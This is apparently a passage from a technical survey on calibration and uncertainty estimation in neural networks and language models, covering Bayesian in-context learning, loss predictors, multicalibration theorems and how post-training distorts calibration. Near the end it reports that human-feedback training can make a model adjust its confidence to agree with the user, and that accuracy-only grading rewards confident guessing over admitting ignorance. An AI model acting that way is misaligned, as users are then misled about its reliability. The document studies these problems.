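The experiments are only indirect evidence that networks do this. In Mikulik and colleagues' tasks with bell-shaped noise, the noise level was the same in every episode, so the networks had to infer only the mean. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained transformers on mixtures of several families of tasks and raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. With more noise, identifying the right family took more examples, and the transformer's errors fell as a Bayesian predictor's did. This tested how the network identifies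 tasks from noisy data, not whether it can estimate an unknown noise level.

Transformers can represent this kind of uncertainty. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior distribution over a statistical model's hidden quantities, instead of a single prediction. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods that redo the calculation for each dataset.

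### Inferring the reliability of a source

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) provide more direct evidence about unreliable sources in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They trained small transformers on tasks where a hidden list of five numbers determined the output for each input. The network could receive a description, which was an approximate version of the list, as well as worked examples. The description belonged to the right task 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the network. Nothing in the input gave this figure, so the network had to learn it from training.

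Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of a description by the number of worked examples that would improve predictions as much. When descriptions were always right and fairly precise, the networks got the equivalent of 14.3 examples from each, compared with 16.1 for an exact Bayesian predictor. Networks trained on descriptions that were 90% reliable gave them a weight of about 0.88, close to the ideal 0.9. But they kept this weight when every test description was right, and so got only 60% of the possible value. Without examples, they could not tell that the source had improved.

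The opposite mistake, made by a network that had learned to rely completely on descriptions, did little harm when one in ten descriptions was wrong. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, complete reliance then raises the average squared error by about 5% over the ideal weight, because the wrong descriptions cause most of the error in either case. Needlessly discounting reliable descriptions more than doubles the error, which is otherwise small.

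An imprecise description and an unreliable one can be equally useful at first, but their values diverge once worked examples let the learner check them. For an exact Bayesian predictor, a very precise description with a 10% chance of being wrong is initially worth only 4.7 examples. After 100 examples, it is worth another 83.5, because by then the predictor can usually tell whether the description fits. A vague description that always belongs to the right task can also start at 4.7, but after 100 examples it is worth less than half an example.

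Nguyen and colleagues also tested commercial language models, which had not trained on these tasks. Each prompt contained a few noisy numbers and an estimate of their mean, along with a statement that the estimate had a 10% chance of being wrong. The model had to predict the next number. The estimate helped an exact Bayesian predictor as much as 5.0 extra numbers would have, but it helped a predictor that always gave the estimate a 90% chance of being right only as much as 0.3 extra numbers. When GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, they matched the Bayesian predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained about two thirds as much. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 gained the equivalent of only about 1 extra number.

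These models could work out whether a particular statement was wrong, but they had explicit support, because the prompt told them how often such statements are wrong. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which language models learned from past interactions how far to trust their peers. It also describes work by Ashkinaze and colleagues that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. When the models in Nguyen and colleagues' test answered without reasoning, they made the second mistake, failing to use the correct figure that the prompt had given them.

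### What the training tasks must supply

A network learns to estimate only what varies between its training tasks. If every training coin landed heads 80% of the time, the best strategy would be to always forecast 80%, and the network would never learn to update its forecast. Similarly, it would not learn to estimate a source's reliability if the source were always right, or a noise level if the level never changed.

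Networks also learn from their training tasks whether evidence from one domain is informative about another. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. In one set of tasks, some symbols were common whatever came before them. In another, the probabilities after one symbol gave no information about the probabilities after any other. The paper measured forecasts made just after a symbol had appeared for the first time. In one test of the first kind, the network's forecast beat an even guess by 0.79 bits (log loss measured with base-2 logarithms). In the second kind, the gain was below 0.0005 bits, which is correct because the earlier symbols were uninformative. A network trained on many subjects might likewise learn whether a bad record in law predicts a bad start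 in accounting.

The network must also receive the outcomes during the task. The coin predictor receives each toss before it forecasts the next, and Wang and colleagues' network received its rewards as input. Without feedback, a network can only apply the average reliability from training, as Nguyen and colleagues' networks did with their weight of 0.88. Ortega and colleagues add that developers must not reveal which task the network is in. If each coin were labeled with its chance of heads, the network could use the label instead of learning from the tosses.

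Networks need to be bigger and train longer to learn subtle patterns. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, and the secret code linking symbols to pairs was new in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, an exact Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 bits per symbol compared with one that knew the true probabilities. Transformers with eight layers lost 0.040, while those with two layers and less training lost 0.13 to 0.14, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs.

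### Tasks unlike those in training

A network that imitates a Bayesian predictor also imitates its failures when the true process is not among the predictor's hypotheses. Suppose a network trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time receives a fair coin. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4^(*h* − *t*) to 1, so a lead of two for either side gives odds of 16 to 1 for the coin that favours that side. After 100 tosses, there is a 92% chance that one side leads by at least two, in which case the predictor gives that side a probability of more than 76%, and more tosses don't correct this overconfidence.

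Training on too wide a range of coins adds much less loss than training on too narrow a range. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any chance of heads. On new 20% and 80% coins, the narrowly trained network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the broadly trained network's. The difference between the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits. On a fair coin, the narrow Bayesian predictor would lose about 68 bits more than the broad one over 256 tosses.

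Feder and Urbanke tested whether transformers follow Bayesian predictors into such failures. They trained a transformer on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of values, this time with a fixed code, and then shuffled the symbols. From the training tasks alone, they calculated that a Bayesian predictor with the old code would end up losing 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, that predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. A loss of that size means that the transformer typically gave the next symbol about a fifth of its true probability. The transformers trained with a new code in every sequence faced a similar problem with fewer symbols, and the largest almost solved it.

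Change during a task causes a slower kind of failure. When Feder and Urbanke replaced the rules behind both values after 256 symbols, the network kept averaging old and new evidence. At symbol 1,024, its loss was still 0.35 bits per symbol higher than on an unchanged source. It had trained only on stable sources, so it behaved like the assistant whose tally of 1,000 old answers barely shifts after a software update. Wang and colleagues' network adapted to changes because it had trained on them.

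Developers could add more kinds of task, but they can't include everything. Ortega and colleagues also point out that minimising the average loss produces strategies that ignore rare disasters. They suggest adjusting the mixture of training tasks according to how well the network does on each, which can make the network more cautious. But they know of no adequate theory of which tasks a developer must include to give a network a particular ability.

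Nobody designs the mixture in this way for language models. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a network with limited memory trains on one long stream of data, because the stream contains many stretches that work like separate tasks. But developers can't easily control what the network learns from these stretches. Feder and Urbanke expect a language model to keep making avoidable errors on text unlike its training data, however long the prompt. They also expect that the comparison with Bayesian prediction should no longer hold where the training data don't come from a stable family of sources.

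Ordinary text also contains many claims followed by evidence for or against them, which could teach a model how reliable various kinds of sources are. But it rarely includes the model's own answers along with whether they were correct. A model may therefore learn to judge other sources by their track records without learning much about its own reliability, unless developers add that feedback, for example by showing agents their own failures.

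## Training a second predictor to forecast the first one's errors

Developers can supply this feedback directly by checking a model's answers and training a second model, the loss predictor, to forecast how large the first model's loss will be on a new case. This is the simplest kind of explicit support, because developers measure the errors and the loss predictor fits them like any other data.

### Learning from held-out errors

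*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), short for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction", gives a general recipe for this. The developer runs the trained main model on examples it has never seen and records its loss on each one. A loss predictor then learns to forecast these losses from the inputs. The developer subtracts from each forecast an estimate of the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. The remainder is an estimate of the *excess risk*, which a better model or more data could remove.

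Suppose the main model predicts a number *f*, while the true outcomes for that input scatter around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². Its expected squared loss is

*σ*² + (*f* − *μ*)².

The loss predictor estimates the whole sum. Subtracting an estimate of *σ*² leaves an estimate of (*f* − *μ*)², the avoidable part.

The loss predictor has to be trained on examples that are new to the first model, because a model usually fits its training data more closely than other data. A model that had memorised its training examples would make no errors on them, and a loss predictor trained on those results would predict zero error for every input. The new examples should also resemble the cases the model will later be used on.

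The fitting step assumes that the errors follow a pattern the loss predictor can find. Single losses are very noisy. The assistant in the earlier example states 77.5% confidence in every answer but gets 95% of chemistry questions and 60% of legal questions right. Its squared loss is 0.051 when it is right and 0.601 when it is wrong. A loss predictor trained with squared error learns the average loss in each subject, which is 0.078 in chemistry and 0.271 in law.

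Subtracting the irreducible noise requires an estimate of it, and Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. If the outcomes contain no noise, the estimate is zero. If someone can repeat a measurement, as biologists do with laboratory assays, the variance of the repeats estimates the noise. Otherwise, the developer can skip the subtraction and use the whole expected loss as a pessimistic estimate of the excess risk. That works for ranking cases if the noise is about the same everywhere.

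In the example, it is not. If a predictor can use only a question's subject, the best possible forecast is 95% in chemistry and 60% in law, and the expected loss divides as follows.

| | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 77.5% confidence | 0.0781 | 0.2706 |
| Loss of the best forecast for the subject | 0.0475 | 0.2400 |
| Excess risk | 0.0306 | 0.0306 |

The assistant's loss is more than three times as high in law, but the avoidable part, the excess risk, is the same in both subjects. Total loss is the right measure for deciding which answers to send to a human expert, but excess risk is the right one for deciding where the confidence estimates most need work, and it gives no reason to prioritize law. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers, using two images that the two criteria would reject in opposite orders. When both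 criteria rank cases similarly, a single score is almost optimal for either purpose.

The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss when most of the loss is irreducible. If the predicted loss for law is 10% too low, the estimated excess risk falls from 0.031 to 0.004.

The usual alternative is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. Lahlou and colleagues object that this misses errors the models share. If every model is too simple in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer. The Bayesian learner with no hypothesis narrower than "law" had the same problem. A loss predictor can detect these errors because it learns from actual mistakes.

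### When the main model keeps learning

A learner that chooses its own new examples can record its loss on each one just before training on it, so it doesn't need to set data aside. But those losses soon go out of date, because the main model usually improves most where it has just collected data. A loss predictor given only the input would keep forecasting large errors there.

Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the loss predictor extra inputs that describe the current state of the main model's knowledge, such as how densely the training data cover the area around the new case and how much the predictions of a group of models differ on it. The loss predictor can then learn general rules that remain useful after the main model changes, for example that errors are large where data are sparse. In their tests, the input alone was not enough to predict errors well. To produce the loss predictor's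 first training examples, they hide part of the initial data, train a temporary model on the rest and record its errors on the hidden part.

One test of the method used a network that sorted photographs into ten classes with 93.9% accuracy. The loss predictor was trained using temporary networks that had not seen some of the classes, so photographs from those classes were unfamiliar to them. It was then tested on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten classes. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual loss, compared with 0.381 for the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks. The two methods tied at telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.933. The test did not subtract the irreducible part of the loss, because measuring it would have required a study of how consistently people label the photographs.

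The forecasts also helped a learner decide where to search next. In a search for the highest point of a ten-dimensional function with many local peaks, a standard method got stuck on a lower peak, while the version that used the loss predictor consistently found the highest one. The comparison used only three runs.

### What a model's confidence already implies about its loss

A loss predictor is useful only if it knows something that the main model's own output doesn't already reveal. A model that states a probability *p* also implies a forecast of its loss. If *p* is correct, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score reduces to

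*p*(1 − *p*).

Gollakota and colleagues use this self-estimate as the baseline that a loss predictor has to beat. At 77.5% confidence, the assistant's self-estimate is 0.174 in both subjects, which is higher than its actual loss in chemistry and lower than its actual loss in law.

If the true chance is *q*, the gap between the actual expected loss and the self-estimate is

(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

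The gap is the miscalibration multiplied by a factor that depends only on the stated confidence. In law, the gap is (−0.175) × (−0.55), or 0.096. In chemistry, the assistant is underconfident by as much as it is overconfident in law, so the gap is −0.096.

That factor makes some miscalibration invisible. The table shows the gap when the true chance is always 17.5 percentage points below the stated one.

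| Stated confidence | Self-estimate of loss | Actual expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.275 | 0.035 |
| 77.5% | 0.174 | 0.271 | 0.096 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.205 | 0.157 |

An answer given with 50% confidence has a squared loss of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. An assistant that gave every answer 50% confidence would therefore forecast its own loss perfectly, even in a subject where it was right 95% of the time. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot. Every proper scoring rule of the usual kind has one, but not always at the same probability, so an auditor can avoid the problem by predicting several different losses.

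### What the loss predictor can see

Gollakota and colleagues classify loss predictors by their inputs. A *prediction-only* loss predictor receives just the main model's probability. An *input-aware* one also receives the case itself, such as the text of the question. A *representation-aware* one receives a further description of the case, which may come from the main model's internal activity or from another source, such as another model or a human expert. Many systems that predict whether a language model's answer is correct use its internal activity as input.

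A prediction-only loss predictor cannot improve on the assistant's self-estimate, because its only input is always 77.5% and the average loss at that prediction equals the self-estimate. An input-aware loss predictor also receives the question, so it can identify legal questions and forecast a loss of 0.271 for them.

The general theorem makes this precise. A loss predictor's *advantage* is the mean squared error of the self-estimate, as a forecast of the actual loss, minus that of the loss predictor. The theorem compares the best advantage in a given class of loss predictors with the main model's multicalibration error, which is computed with weights derived from those same loss predictors:

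½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage).

For the right-hand side, the class must also include blends of each loss predictor with the self-estimate. A prediction-only loss predictor can have an advantage only if ordinary calibration fails. An input-aware one can have an advantage only if multicalibration fails over groups defined by the inputs, and a representation-aware one only if it fails over groups defined by the extra description.

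The proof of the left-hand side is short. The loss differs from the self-estimate by (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss predictor's forecast can improve on the self-estimate only if it departs from it, on average, in the same direction as this difference. In that case *y* − *p* is predictable from the loss predictor's inputs, which is a failure of multicalibration.

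For the assistant, the best input-aware loss predictor has an advantage of 0.096², or about 0.009, and the weighted multicalibration error is also 0.009. Given that advantage, the theorem alone would allow a multicalibration error anywhere from 0.005 to 0.096. The bounds are also loose in the other direction, because a multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

Finding errors this way takes as much data as looking for miscalibration directly. It takes about 31 marked legal questions before the assistant's average loss is expected to be two standard errors above its self-estimate, and the same number before its accuracy is expected to be two standard errors below its stated confidence. The numbers match because the loss contains the same information as whether each answer was right.

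### Correcting the prediction instead

If a loss predictor can forecast that the assistant will do worse than it expects in law, the assistant's confidence in law can be corrected. Dividing the gap by (1 − 2*p*) recovers the miscalibration:

0.775 + 0.096/(−0.55) = 0.60.

The same step gives a confidence of 95% in chemistry. The self-estimates are then 0.048 for chemistry and 0.240 for law, which match the actual losses, so the loss predictor can't improve on them. The correction also improves the average Brier score, which a separate warning about law would have left unchanged. The legal answers are no better than before, but the assistant's confidence now shows that they are less reliable.

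A corrected prediction also serves users with different priorities. A bank and its customers might weigh the same mistake very differently, and each would otherwise need its own loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues prove that one suitably multicalibrated model can estimate its own loss nearly as well as the best loss predictor in a chosen class, for every loss in an infinite family. Ordinary calibration is not enough for this. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee a low loss, whereas multicalibration over a rich set of groups does.

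A learner can also correct forecasts as they come in. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) studies learners that see another forecaster's probability, announce their own and then see the outcome. The learner aims for a loss no larger than the forecaster's loss minus the forecaster's calibration error. Applying this to all of the assistant's answers together would not reduce the loss, since the forecast of 77.5% is right on average. Applying it to each subject separately could remove the excess loss of 0.031, so somebody still has to choose the groups, as with the hierarchical models.

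### When a separate loss predictor still helps

A loss predictor can still help when it has information that the main model lacked. For example, the assistant's 60% accuracy in law could again combine 80% on long-standing statutes with 20% on recently amended ones. If it states 60% confidence on every legal question, its self-estimate is always 0.240. Given the date of each statute, a loss predictor can forecast a loss of 0.20 for the old ones and 0.32 for the amended ones. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays from many hospitals. The model may be multicalibrated for everything visible in the X-rays, but the hospital also has the patient's history. But this history could improve the diagnosis as well as the forecast of its error.

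This also shows that "irreducible" randomness depends on what information a predictor has. The best forecast for law has a loss of 0.24 without the dates and 0.16 with them, so a third of the loss that seemed irreducible was due to the missing dates.

Loss predictors can also help during training. Some networks have two outputs, or heads, that share most of their internal layers. One head makes the prediction and the other forecasts its loss. By the theorem, if the loss head has a clear advantage at the end of training, the prediction head is not using information available inside its own network. Ideally, then, the loss head becomes redundant. Gollakota and colleagues compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to detect fakes. The second network is useful during training, but by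 the end it ideally can't distinguish generated images from real ones.

If both heads of a two-headed network learn from the same examples, the loss head learns only from errors on the training data, which are a poor guide to errors on new cases. Lahlou and colleagues criticise an early design from 2019 for this reason.

Some models produce outputs that don't imply a probability of being correct, so the argument about redundancy doesn't apply to them directly. Segment Anything, a 2023 image model, outlines objects and has a separate head that predicts how well each outline will overlap with the true object. The head also helped to collect the model's training data.

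### Experiments on loss prediction

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theorem on two datasets, one about credit card defaults and the other about a bank's marketing. They trained six types of model and measured calibration error in 13 groups of people in one dataset and 15 in the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then tested whether four types of input-aware loss predictor could predict each model's loss better than the model's self-estimate did.

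The loss predictors did better when the model's calibration error in its worst group was higher. For models that were badly calibrated overall, such as naive Bayes classifiers, they also had a larger advantage in the worse-calibrated groups. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated, the advantage was negligible in every group. This suggests that on simple tabular data, ordinary training can leave a loss predictor with almost no advantage.

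In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data. They used the other 20% to fit a small loss predictor, which used the classifier's internal features to forecast whether each answer would be wrong. The classifier's own estimate of its chance of error was 1 minus the probability it gave to its chosen class. The loss predictor improved on this estimate more when the task was harder.

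As training went on, the loss predictor gained almost no advantage over ordinary classifiers on photographs in ten classes, a large advantage on photographs in 100 classes, and a larger one on photographs of 196 car models. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant, did not prevent this advantage, but averaging an ensemble of five classifiers prevented it on all three datasets.

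Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to how confidence ranks the answers. A correction that maps each confidence level to another without ever reversing their order cannot improve the ranking. It could change the assistant's 77.5% to another number, but that number would still be the same for chemistry and law. Temperature scaling can reorder answers when there are more than two classes, but rarely by much. An ensemble or a correction that takes the subject into account can reorder them substantially, which matters for a system that declines the questions it is least certain about.

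They plotted how much the loss predictor's advantage had changed since the first pass through the training data, so a flat line could also mean that the advantage was there from the start and stayed constant. They also conclude that a classifier's ranking is close to ideal when the loss predictor can't beat the classifier's self-estimate. That is too strong, because a small loss predictor may lack the data, capacity or information to find the remaining errors.

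### Uncertainty about a probability

A loss predictor forecasts something observable. A *second-order predictor* goes further and outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For example, the earlier priors Beta(8, 2) and Beta(1.6, 0.4) both have a mean of 80% but represent different amounts of uncertainty. Developers would like to train such predictors in the ordinary way, with a loss that compares each output with one observed outcome.

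This can't reward honesty about the doubt. Suppose one assistant believes Beta(8, 2) about its accuracy in a new subject and another believes Beta(1.6, 0.4). Both expect their next answer to be right with probability 80%. If either reports a distribution *D*, its expected loss is

0.8 × loss(*D*, right) + 0.2 × loss(*D*, wrong).

Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss for both assistants, so the same reports are best for both. No loss function can incentivize each assistant to report its own belief rather than the other's.

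Some losses reward false certainty. One averages the Brier score over the reported distribution. The expected score is then 0.160 plus the variance of the report, or 0.175 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.213 for Beta(1.6, 0.4). Either assistant would minimize its expected score by claiming to be certain that its accuracy is exactly 80%. Designers often counteract this by adding a penalty for straying too far from a flat distribution, but the reported doubt then depends on how strong they make the penalty.

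Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied predictions of both classes and numbers, and concluded that there seems to be no loss that rewards honest second-order reports in the way that proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. They also state a theorem that, under certain conditions, an honest report can't even be among those that minimise the loss. This appears too strong, because the Brier score of the average probability meets one of those conditions and an honest report does minimise it. But that score doesn't depend on the reported uncertainty about the probability, so their practical conclusion stands.

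Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of suitable data. Outcomes can be used to test a predicted probability, but testing a distribution over probabilities would require a sample of probabilities, and each case has only one true probability. They therefore think that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which will influence how much doubt the learner reports.

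### Ways around the limit

The argument assumes one outcome per case. With two outcomes, the beliefs above lead to different predictions. The chance that two answers in the same new subject are both right is 65.5% under Beta(8, 2) and 69.3% under Beta(1.6, 0.4), compared with 64% if the accuracy is known to be 80%. This is also why meta-trained networks, which see many tosses of each coin, can learn how much evidence they have.

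*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) presents a method that needs several independent labels for each input, such as different people's judgements of one photograph. The method guarantees that the model's estimate of randomness matches the true average randomness over the inputs that receive the same prediction. Even a few labels per input can be informative, but many datasets have only one. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per input, which is 1,000 for ten classes and three labels.

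DEUP partly avoids the problem because its loss predictor learns an average loss, and squared error is a suitable way to train it. Lahlou and colleagues also respond to an earlier version of the criticism by noting that the loss predictor's extra inputs let it distinguish a familiar case from an unfamiliar one with the same prediction. But the problem remains when DEUP subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss, because single outcomes don't show how large that part is. Estimating it requires repeated measurements or outside knowledge.

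Developers can also train a single network to reproduce the average and spread of an ensemble's predictions. The ensemble supplies the missing level of data by giving several probabilities for each case, so the network can learn how much the members disagree. It also inherits any errors they share. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) adds that ensembles vary the model while keeping the input fixed, so their spread doesn't directly measure how much a prediction would change if the model received more or less of the evidence.

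Despite this limit, interest in second-order predictors is growing, according to *probly* (2026). *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that full Bayesian methods have a sound basis but take too much computation, while second-order predictors are efficient but their training objectives have no principled connection to ignorance. It proposes replacing probabilities with possibility theory, a different mathematical way to represent incomplete knowledge.

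*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) accepts that a model can't learn faithful second-order uncertainty by minimising a loss, but warns against concluding that such uncertainty is useless to people making decisions. Suppose two assistants are each 80% sure of their next answer, one after a thousand marked answers and the other after two. Both should make the same bet on that answer, but only the second has much to gain from checking a few more before it decides how far to rely on itself.

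## Calibration that language models acquire without being trained for it

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. The result is called a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Many base models are well calibrated even though, unlike loss predictors, they haven't learned from answers that somebody has marked. Post-training often damages this calibration.

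### Confidence from repeated answers

Calibration is easy to check on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and the model gives each letter a probability. It is harder to check on open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

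Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They put each question to the model 50 times, sampling each token with the probability the model gave it, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The most common meaning counts as the model's answer, and the share of samples with that meaning counts as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model is 70% confident, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A model calibrated by this measure is *semantically calibrated*.

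The share measures *output consistency*, or how concentrated a model's answers to one question are. A model could easily be consistent and wrong, so any match between consistency and accuracy needs an explanation.

### Why predicting text can produce it

Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. One could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Its confidence on those questions would fall to 60%, and its average log loss would fall by

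0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

per question. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should not leave such an easy improvement unused. Nakkiran and colleagues prove an exact version of the link. A model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, which raises or lowers the top answer's probability according to the model's confidence, would reduce its loss. The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues about loss predictors rests on the same idea, that a predictable error is a chance to improve the prediction.

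The equivalence doesn't show that training will find the improvement. A model writes one token at a time, so to move probability away from "Paris" it has to change its first token, before it has given any answer. This requires it to predict how its answers will be distributed, but not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can predict this distribution could make the adjustment with a small additional circuit. They assume that pretraining learns such easy adjustments, and support the assumption only with a weaker theorem. Their full explanation is therefore a conjecture, but it predicts where calibration should fail.

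### Which models pass

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four collections: one of school mathematics, one of mostly competition-level mathematics, one of trivia, and one of facts chosen to be hard for earlier chatbots. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for the mathematics, after writing out its reasoning step by step (*chain of thought*).

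Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. This included models with less than a billion parameters, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on the harder mathematics are typical of base models answering directly, and they show how large the calibration failures can be in other settings. The figures are calibration errors, so 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 2 percentage points on average.

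| | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base model, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base model, with reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| After post-training, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| After post-training, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| After post-training, with reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

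An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. Some models, especially Qwen's, reasoned at length even when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses, which may have contributed to this figure.

Reasoning disrupts calibration because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict what answer they will produce. On school mathematics, reasoning made base models underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but individual attempts often went wrong, so that answer made up much less than 100% of the samples.

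To test whether calibration depends on a model's foreknowledge of its answer, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a question alone, the answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted these answers well, the model was well calibrated. The add-ons predicted poorly when the model reasoned before answering, and also when the smallest model wrote full sentences. The test doesn't require marked answers, so a developer could use it to anticipate poor calibration before anyone has checked the model's answers.

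The theory implies that a base model should be calibrated within each subject if it can also recognise which subject a question belongs to. Such a model should therefore avoid the mistake of the assistant that states 77.5% confidence in both chemistry and law. The theory doesn't imply calibration within groups that the model can't easily recognise, such as questions about recently amended statutes. It also applies only to questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a model to be miscalibrated where that text repeats a popular misconception.

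Image classifiers are often less well calibrated than language models, even though many of them also train on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often continue while the loss on new images gets worse.

### What post-training changes

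Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers using the same loss as in pretraining. Developers may then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good ones. Neither method uses a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities, so there is no theoretical reason to expect the model to be calibrated afterwards.

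Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. OpenAI had published a similar comparison for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

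Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident without destroying any of its knowledge. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 60% probability of being right and answer B a 40% probability. If the model gives the answers in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas if it always gives A, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving A, which raises its measured confidence to 100% while its accuracy is 60%.

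In practice, post-training rewards more than correctness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. It attributes the damage to calibration to developers optimising what they measure, which is mostly accuracy. Developers can instead train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this by rewarding agreement among a model's samples when that agreement tracks correctness.

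### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, then by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that imitates the text will state dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

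For a perfectly calibrated model in a simplified version of this situation, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is almost certainly at least

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*,

where *s* is the share of statements that appear once and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20%, the minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of the text.

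Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a fabrication.

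They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing, but a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is then worth more than abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which holds exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Some school examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few new tests of honesty would carry little weight beside them.

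The proposal would reward a model for abstaining at the right times, but it would not restore calibrated frequencies, because the reward still favours giving the likelier answer every time. With a threshold of 50%, always answering A in the earlier example earns 0.2 points on average, while choosing between A and B in proportion to their probabilities earns only 0.04.

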